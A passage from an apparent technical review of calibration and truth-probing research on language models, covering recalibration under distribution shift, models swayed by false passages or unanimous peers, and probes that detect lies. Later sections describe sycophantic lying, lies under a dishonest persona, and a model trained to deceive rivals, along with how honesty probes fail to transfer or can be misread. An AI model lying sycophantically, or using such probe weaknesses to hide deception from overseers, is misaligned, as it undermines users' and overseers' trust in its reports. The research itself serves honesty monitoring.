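| Finlay and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 0.16 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT with Damani's reward | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.09 / 0.18 |

The rows use different models and questions, so small differences between them mean little. In every row, training for calibration more than halved the error on familiar questions and reduced it considerably on unfamiliar ones. The error on unfamiliar questions was still at least twice as large. Within these averages, calibration varied widely between subjects. Finlay and colleagues' larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics. On SimpleQA, where both of their models were right only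 about 5% of the time, the ECE implies an average confidence of roughly 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one.

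## Experiments on recalibration and on confidence under distribution shift

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidences without changing the model, using a function fitted on labelled examples from outside the training data. Damani and colleagues instead change the model by rewarding it for calibrated confidence. Recalibration takes little data or computing, but it relies on later inputs resembling the labelled examples.

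### Three ways to adjust a confidence

A classifier first computes a score for each label, known as a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number T before the conversion, so label k has the probability

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where zₖ is the label's logit. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled examples. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, as when Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5 to remove most of the miscalibration after RLHF.

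*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling cannot reduce accuracy, because it leaves the most probable label unchanged. But with more than two labels, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, one input might have probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0. At a temperature of 2, their top probabilities become about 0.47 and 0.55, so the second input now has the higher confidence.

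Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, applies to questions with two possible outcomes. It multiplies the logit z by a constant and adds another:

$$q = \sigma(az + b).$$

With two labels, temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The constant b is useful when an outcome becomes more or less common. When the model moves from a place where half of the patients are ill to a clinic where 10% are, setting a = 1 and b = ln(1/9) turns a forecast of 0.8 into the correct 0.31. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a forecast of 0.5 unchanged for every T.

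Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original confidence should never receive a lower adjusted one. If sⱼ is the confidence in answer j, and yⱼ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the method finds

$$f = \arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_j \bigl(f(s_j) - y_j\bigr)^2.$$

For example, a model might give confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to 20 answers each, of which 10, 15 and 13 are right. The observed frequencies are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.65. The last two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both groups their joint frequency of 0.7. The method never reverses the order of two answers, but it can give the same confidence to answers that the model had ranked differently.

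### Early results on image classifiers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were overconfident and compared recalibration methods. They also looked for the source of the problem in experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew as they made networks deeper or wider. It was also higher when they used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and when they weakened the penalty on large weights. They do not claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

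One of their training runs suggests how overconfidence can arise. Once a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, it can lower its log loss on them further only by becoming more confident. Later in the run, the share of new images the network labeled wrongly fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on new images rose, which means its probabilities had become worse.

Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most of the image and text datasets, often better than methods with many more fitted parameters. It fits a single number, which can correct a network only if the network is overconfident in roughly the same way throughout. This uniform overconfidence therefore seems to have been the main fault. Guo and colleagues state that their comparison assumes the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

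### Recalibrating the confidence that language models write

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied isotonic regression to the confidence that language models state. They asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy was between 8.5% and 32.9%, and ECE was between 0.49 and 0.84. They then fitted the regression for five of the models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000.

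Besides ECE, they report a score of their own, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). It averages the points from Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme over all confidence thresholds, but with equal weights instead of those that lead to the Brier score. An answer with confidence s then receives

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if right,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer costs about 0.19 points at a confidence of 0.5 and 3.6 points at 0.99. A model that always abstains scores 0.

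| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 mini | 19.6% | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 |

The paper's main results give a somewhat lower original ECE for GPT-4o mini (0.842) and gpt-oss-120b (0.585), but these differences are small compared with the improvement.

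The BAS figures show that the improvement is limited. A forecaster that gave every answer a confidence of 0.194, Llama's overall accuracy, would have a BAS of about 0.020. Llama scored 0.024 after recalibration, a difference within the margin of error. The recalibrated confidences reflect how rarely the model is right on these questions, but they do little to identify which answers are right.

The method needs few labelled answers. For gpt-oss-120b, 50 examples gave an ECE of 0.063, about the same as 1,000, while 25 gave 0.137 and 10 gave 0.239. Changing the prompt also helped, and required no labels. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities summing to 1, its BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25.

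They caution that the practical benefit depends on how well the labelled examples reflect the questions users will ask. Their results for GPT-4o illustrate the risk. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.035. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was right 21.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.705, which implies an average confidence of about 0.92. At a stated confidence of about 0.9, therefore, roughly nine in ten MedQA answers were right, but only about one in five SimpleQA answers were. An adjustment fitted on SimpleQA would lower 0.9 to about 0.2, which would make the medical confidences far too low.

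### Why a repair can fail on a different mix of questions

Covariate shift can undo this kind of recalibration, because the adjusted confidence is an average over different kinds of question. If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer but is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, recalibrating it on an even mix lowers its confidence to 0.7. The table shows the recalibrated model's ECE on other mixes, and the ECE of a model that assigns 0.9 to easy questions and 0.5 to hard ones.

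| Share of hard questions | Accuracy | ECE, always 0.9 | ECE, always 0.7 | ECE, 0.9 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

With 80% hard questions, recalibration still helps, although the adjusted confidence is 12 percentage points too high. If all the questions are easy, recalibration makes the confidence less accurate, because the original confidence was already correct. No adjustment based only on the stated confidence could work for every mix of easy and hard questions, because the stated confidence is the same for both. A correction that worked for every mix would also need information that separates easy questions from hard ones.

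The model in the last column stays calibrated because it is calibrated within each group. If g stands for the group and q for the confidence, then on any mix

$$P(\text{right} \mid q) = \sum_g P(g \mid q)\,P(\text{right} \mid q, g) = \sum_g P(g \mid q)\,q = q.$$

Changing the mix of groups alters only the weights P(g | q), which always sum to 1. The argument assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same within each group. If accuracy on hard questions fell from 50% to 30%, a confidence of 0.5 on them would be wrong in every mix that includes them.

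### Calibration across many groups and domains

In practice, nobody knows in advance which groups will matter, so Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, require approximate calibration on every group in a large collection, such as all the groups that a simple rule can define. The groups may overlap. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for a group in which the outcome's frequency among cases with a certain forecast differs noticeably from that forecast, then moves those forecasts towards the observed frequency.

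This process must end, because correcting a gap of size d for a share s of all cases lowers the Brier score by sd². In the example with an even mix, moving the easy questions from 0.7 to 0.9 and the hard ones from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.02 each time, from 0.21 to 0.17. If every correction affects at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 0.05, there can be at most 40,000 corrections. The difficult part is finding a miscalibrated group, which is itself a learning problem and needs enough labelled examples in each group.

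The resulting model should stay approximately calibrated on a new population if that population is a different mix of groups in the collection and outcomes within those groups follow the same pattern as before. The guarantee does not cover cases of a kind absent from the original data, or groups that no rule in the collection can identify.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) study a harder problem in *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization*, where the relation between some inputs and the outcome also changes. They use data from several domains, such as hospitals, and require a model to be calibrated in each. The network that detects only the type of scanner shows why this can help. A patient with a portable scan has an 80% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital but a 50% chance at the second, so the network can be calibrated at both only if it ignores the scanner and always predicts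 0.5.

They prove a general version of this for a linear classifier and simplified data, in which the features follow bell-shaped distributions. Some features have a stable relation to the outcome, while others (the spurious features) relate to it differently in different domains. If there are enough training domains for the number of features, and the domains differ in sufficiently varied ways, a classifier that is calibrated in all of them must give the spurious features no weight. Its calibration then carries over to new domains with the same structure.

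Large neural networks do not meet these assumptions, so the theorem is a reason to try the method on them but does not guarantee that it will work. Checking calibration across domains also cannot detect a proxy that behaves the same way in every training domain. If both hospitals had reserved the portable scanner for sicker patients, the network that relied on the scanner would have passed the calibration check at both.

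### Confidence on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the best-known early test of calibration under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They compared temperature scaling with several other methods, including ensembles, which average the probabilities of separately trained networks.

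As the corruption grew more severe, accuracy fell and calibration generally worsened for every method, and confidence did not fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures, worked well on clean pictures but considerably less well on heavily corrupted ones. Ensembles usually held up best. Good calibration on clean pictures did not reliably predict good calibration on corrupted ones.

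One would expect this pattern from a single temperature, because it corrects the average overconfidence on clean pictures, but corrupted pictures are harder and need a larger correction. The networks in an ensemble can disagree about an unfamiliar picture, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction without requiring labelled examples of the corruption.

### Rewording a question

For a language model, even a change of wording can act as a distribution shift. Cox, Xu and colleagues tested whether rewording a question affects how well a model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones (*Mapping from Meaning*, 2025). They took 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets and sampled 12 answers to each question. In one condition they used the same wording for all 12 answers, and in the others they divided the answers among two to six paraphrases. They measured uncertainty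 by how widely the answers differed in meaning.

The table gives AUROC, which the paper calls calibration although it measures only ranking. Each cell gives the AUROC for one wording, then for six wordings.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.778 / 0.779 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.792 / 0.836 | 0.681 / 0.731 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.835 / 0.864 | 0.692 / 0.720 |

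Paraphrasing helped both post-trained models but made almost no difference to the base model. In a separate comparison with GPT-3.5, it improved the ranking without reducing accuracy, so the gain came from a better measure of uncertainty. If a post-trained model keeps giving one answer to one wording of a question and a different answer to another, sampling from either wording alone makes the model look certain.

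Cox and colleagues also divided the variation among answers into variation within each wording and variation between wordings. With two wordings and six answers to each, they estimate that a model indifferent to wording would have about 17% of the variation between wordings. On TriviaQA the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. They conclude that the base model responds mostly to the meaning of a question, but by this measure it was also sensitive to wording, though somewhat less than the chat model.

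The experiment covers older models and includes only one pair that allows a comparison before and after post-training. It also tests only the models' answers. Testing whether the activations still separate true from false statements after rewording would require different experiments.

### False information in the prompt

Language models often receive documents or messages along with a question, and these may contain errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested the effect of such errors on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages and had another language model rewrite the passages to contain plausible errors. They then sampled 15 answers per question with no passage, the correct passage or the false one.

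Correct passages raised both accuracy and confidence. With false passages, the models gave mostly wrong answers. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the false one, its uncertainty stayed low and in several cases fell further. Ideally it would have risen, since the passage contradicted what the model would otherwise answer.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who was president. Without a passage to read, it began its answer with "Joe" with a probability of about 98%, according to the logits in the paper. After reading a false passage that said a fictitious "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 American presidential election, it began with "Oliver" with a probability above 99.99%.

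Zhou and colleagues show most of these results as distributions without summary numbers, and they compare only the most confident tokens of each response. Their measure of uncertainty depends on the size of the logits, not just on the probabilities. Their results therefore show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. It is debatable whether following the passage is a fault, because systems that look up documents rely on the model to use them. But confidence scores fitted on questions without passages are weak evidence of how often answers based on unreliable documents will be right.

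### Facts that a model always gets right

Even when all of a model's sampled answers agree, misleading context can change its answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then added an invented conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

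A unanimous group of confident peers is strong pressure, although the paper describes this kind of interference as mild. The size of the drop also varied greatly with the set-up. In a later test with the same model, accuracy was between about 62% and 81%, depending on the group of facts, when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. Adding one peer who gave the right answer made the drop much smaller.

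The researchers wanted to predict which facts would survive. They argue that a model should hold a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts, and they measure this with a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB). If p* is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and pᵢ is the share for the i-th of m related questions, then

$$\text{NCB} = p^{*}\,\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\Bigr)^{1/m}.$$

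One model always answered correctly that a certain railway began in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine, but said no when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. If a model had a perfect score on the main question and scores of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on four related questions, its NCB would be about 0.55, while its agreement on the main question alone would be 1.

The main experiment covered 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. For each of four models, the researchers took the facts it always answered correctly and compared the 35% that had the highest NCB to the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows the percentage drop in accuracy after one piece of interference from peers.

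| Model | Lowest NCB | Highest NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Facts with a high NCB were more robust in all four models, and the pattern was similar when the interference was presented as a blog, news report or academic paper. But these facts were also better known and easier, so the score may partly measure how often a fact appears in the training text. Computing NCB also requires the correct answer and verified answers to the related questions, so it can help diagnose weak spots in a model's knowledge but can't provide a confidence for a question whose answer hasn't been checked.

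Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and how often the models gave an answer, but not the models' confidence after the interference. Their results therefore show that accuracy fell on facts that had perfect agreement beforehand, but not whether agreement fell too. If it did, a user who sampled repeatedly with the misleading conversation in the prompt might still notice the problem. Either way, the perfect agreement recorded before the interference would be misleading.

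Asking the models to reconsider their answers usually helped. For Qwen3-30B, it reduced the drop on facts with a low NCB from 28.8% to 16.0%. Chain-of-thought reasoning was less dependable, and for Qwen2.5-32B it increased the drop on these facts from 25.7% to 31.6%.

The researchers also tried to make newly learned facts more robust. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known, and trained it to give the same answers whether a question appeared alone or after related or irrelevant text. Accuracy under interference was then 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary ways of teaching the facts. They acknowledge that the same training could make a model keep repeating a mistake even when the prompt contains the correction.

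## Probing experiments: reading truth from activations and testing transfer

A truth probe uses a model's activations, whereas recalibration and repeated sampling use its outputs. It is fairly easy to make a probe accurate on statements like those in its training set, but harder to make it transfer, meaning that it is also accurate on a different kind of material.

### How researchers build a truth probe

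Training a probe requires statements known to be true or false. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they made true sentences from the rows of a table and false ones by substituting a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" is false because it uses another element's number.

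The researchers then run each statement through the model and record the activations, usually at one layer and one token. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers of Facebook's OPT-6.7b. The 20th layer gave the best average accuracy, 71%, compared with about 65% for the middle and last layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues choose the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

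In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B to choose which token to read activations from. Their prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether this was true. They replaced the activations at one token and layer at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the claim true, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Apart from the city's name and the point where the model gives its answer, the activations that mattered were at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. The model therefore seems to collect information about the whole statement there.

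The last choice is the classifier. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network, but most later researchers use linear probes. They either fit the weights by logistic regression or take the difference between the average activations of true and false statements:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. Suppose true statements start at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds the same amount, anywhere between −1 and 1, to both coordinates. The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), because the unrelated feature cancels out and every statement scores exactly 1 or −1. That direction classifies perfectly but is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means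 transfers about as well as other methods and influences the model's output more.

For the held-out test, Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same classifier applied to BERT, an older language model, reached only 54% on the same sentences. If several examples share a statement, the test should hold out whole statements. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a lie detector built from about 5,000 replies to some 450 statements, with no statement in both the training and test sets. It also scores each probe on types of lie absent from the training data.

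A further control tests whether the probe itself creates the separation. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

### A probe trained without labels

Human labels are least reliable where a probe would be most useful, on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes–no question into a pair of texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". From the activations of each "Yes" text it subtracts the average over all "Yes" texts, and it does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives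 the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

$$\bigl[\,p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\,\bigr]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises low confidence. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and zero for 1 and 0. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so for their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

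Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This made little difference to most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

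Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition as well as truth does. Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features would. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero whichever answers were correct. In their experiments, CCS and other methods without labels picked up prominent features other than knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also notes that the condition should hold for any yes-or-no property, and reports that CCS does not reliably find a good solution on every dataset. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found truth, and checking this still requires labelled questions.

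### Negated statements, "and" and "or"

Probes trained with labels can go wrong in a similar way. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's, failed on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe can learn whether two names are closely associated, as "Paris" and "France" are, instead of whether the statement is true.

Suppose the activations contain a truth feature, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and an association feature, which is 1 if the names in the statement belong together and −1 if they don't. The two features are equal in affirmative statements and have opposite signs in negated ones. For example, "Paris is not in Germany" is true, but Paris and Germany don't belong together. A probe with a weight of 1 on truth and 2 on association gives true affirmative statements a score of 3 and false ones −3. But it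 gives true negated statements −1 and false ones 1, so it ranks the false ones higher.

The probability of the text shows the same reversal. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to affirmative statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but the correlation was −0.63 for their negations, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that tracked only probability could not correctly separate true statements from false ones in both sets.

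*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that a linear probe trained only on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic solved this problem, and the resulting probe also worked on other topics and on unseen types of statement.

Larger models also seem to treat different kinds of statement more alike. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y" in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

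Bao and colleagues tested this more widely by training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They worked on four topics each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's result reflects the models more than the probes. However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe counted as working may rank true statements above false ones only slightly more often than chance.

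For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also met this low standard on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did clearly worse with "or". The same probes also worked on questions and answers. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the model's answers were right. One probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, which implies that it kept about 93% of the right answers and removed about 35% of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues caution that such probes probably measure the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, since models learn from human text.

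### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, this suggests that the model's activations contain correct information that its answer doesn't reflect. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability that a linear probe assigned to an answer with the probability the model gave when asked directly. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with each method and with a weighted average of the two probabilities.

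| Questions | Asked directly | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (school science) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The researchers sorted the disagreements between the model's answers and the probe by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model is confident in a wrong answer while the probe is uncertain, for example giving the right answer a probability of 55%. In "deception", both are confident but only the probe is right. The researchers took this term from earlier papers and make no claim about the model's intentions. In "heterogeneity", the model's answers are more accurate on some questions and the probe is more accurate on others.

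Most disagreements were of the first or third kind. Confident disagreements were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers, rather than from confident knowledge missing from the model's outputs.

The comparison also favours the probe because it trains on labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used only one prompt for each experiment and think better prompts would probably change the pattern.

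### Statements that are neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises three assumptions behind probing. The first is that every statement can be placed somewhere between true and false. A probe with two labels must do this even for statements about which the model has no information. The second is that human labels match what the model has learned. A model may never have encountered the city of Bissau, so labelling "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false would train the probe on knowledge the model doesn't have. The third is that the last token carries the information, although the truth of "Boston is in the US" is settled as soon as "US" appears.

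Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote true and false statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their probe examines every token, identifies those that carry the strongest signal, and gives separate probabilities for true, false and neither. They compared it with earlier probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

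The researchers used conformal prediction to give the two-way probes a "neither" option. This method turns scores into a set of plausible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and a set with both labels or none counted as "neither". These probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, and they transferred poorly to other subjects. The new probe did best on both the invented statements and transfer. When asked directly, many of the models chose one label far too often.

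The paper also argues that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, because the direction for "true" was not the exact reverse of the direction for "false". The design may partly explain this. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for invented ones, and the second is 1 for familiar names and 0 for invented ones. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites. But the difference in means between true statements and all others points along (1.5, 0.5), and the difference between false statements and all others points along (−1.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.8, while that of exact opposites is −1.

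Invented names also differ from real ones in ways that have little to do with truth, so the "neither" signal may partly reflect unfamiliar wording. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their results need to be tested on more natural examples of things a model doesn't know.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

By 2025, some researchers had reported a truth direction that works across many subjects, while others had found nearly unrelated directions for different tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that both are right. Activations may contain some directions that work for every kind of truth, some for several kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of these, so a general direction may still exist even if the probe fails on other kinds.

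They tested five kinds of truth:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils at sea level.
- Logical, such as a valid chain of "if" statements.
- Fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- Ethical, where the label is whether people generally consider an action right.

Another language model generated most of the statements, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand.

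They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again, adding the user's preferred answer and an invented biography of the user. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. The honest comparison had the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, and the model kept its original one. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and the researchers counted true ones as lies.

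The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's examples and on some earlier tests of lying for a purpose, such as concealing insider trading. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

Two natural explanations of what a probe measures predict opposite scores on the expectation-inverted items. A probe that tracked only whether statements were true would rank these items in reverse and score near 0, while one that tracked what the user expected would score near 1. The actual score was 0.55, which fits neither explanation. In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it partly reversed the ranking.

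A single probe trained on all the datasets performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist. It is a weaker result than transfer, because the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. If one kind of truth lay along the first coordinate and another along the second, the sum of the two coordinates would separate both, even though they had nothing in common. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

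To look for the narrower directions, they first found a direction that worked on all the datasets, removed it from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first such direction classified logical statements with 85% accuracy and insider trading with 100%. After removing the general directions and those shared by several kinds of truth, they still found directions that were accurate on one kind and close to chance on the others. In a separate test, they erased the information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes failed on some kinds but not others, which suggests that many directions work for several kinds of truth but not all.

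### The geometry that predicts transfer

One would expect a probe to transfer if its direction is similar to that of a probe trained on the new material. The ordinary cosine similarity between directions predicted transfer only moderately, with an R² of 0.56 (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for). Ying and colleagues used a version that takes account of how the activations vary:

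$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. The R² rose to 0.98. This matters because the activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Where they hardly vary, a probe's weights have almost no effect on its scores.

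For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the first coordinate accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores.

The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test items. If one probe was trained on that material and is almost always right, a probe that agrees with it must also do well, so the high R² is less surprising than it looks. The formula explains why transfer succeeds or fails between labelled kinds of truth, but researchers cannot use it to predict failures on an unlabelled kind, because computing it requires a probe trained on that kind.

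### The effect of post-training on truth directions

Sycophantic lying was more separate from other kinds of falsehood after post-training. In the 8B and 70B Llama base models, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After post-training, the AUROC fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. The directions also became less similar, and the pattern was the same in Qwen models.

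Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. They found that the two changes occur together but did not test whether one causes the other. An AUROC of 0.74 is also weak, so even in a base model, detecting sycophantic lies reliably would require examples of them.

### When the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score well below 0.5 on a model trained to deceive. Such a score is therefore not enough to show that the activations no longer contain the truth.

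In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user, who is either an ally or a rival, asks for the bit. The model's task is to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt specifies a new code of two letters for the answer, so a probe cannot rely on a particular letter.

| Secret bit | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
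| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training one probe on the true bit and another on the prescribed answer, using only these conversations, produces the same probe twice because the labels are identical. The training data can't show which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement of training labels perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is always 1 minus its AUROC for the truth.

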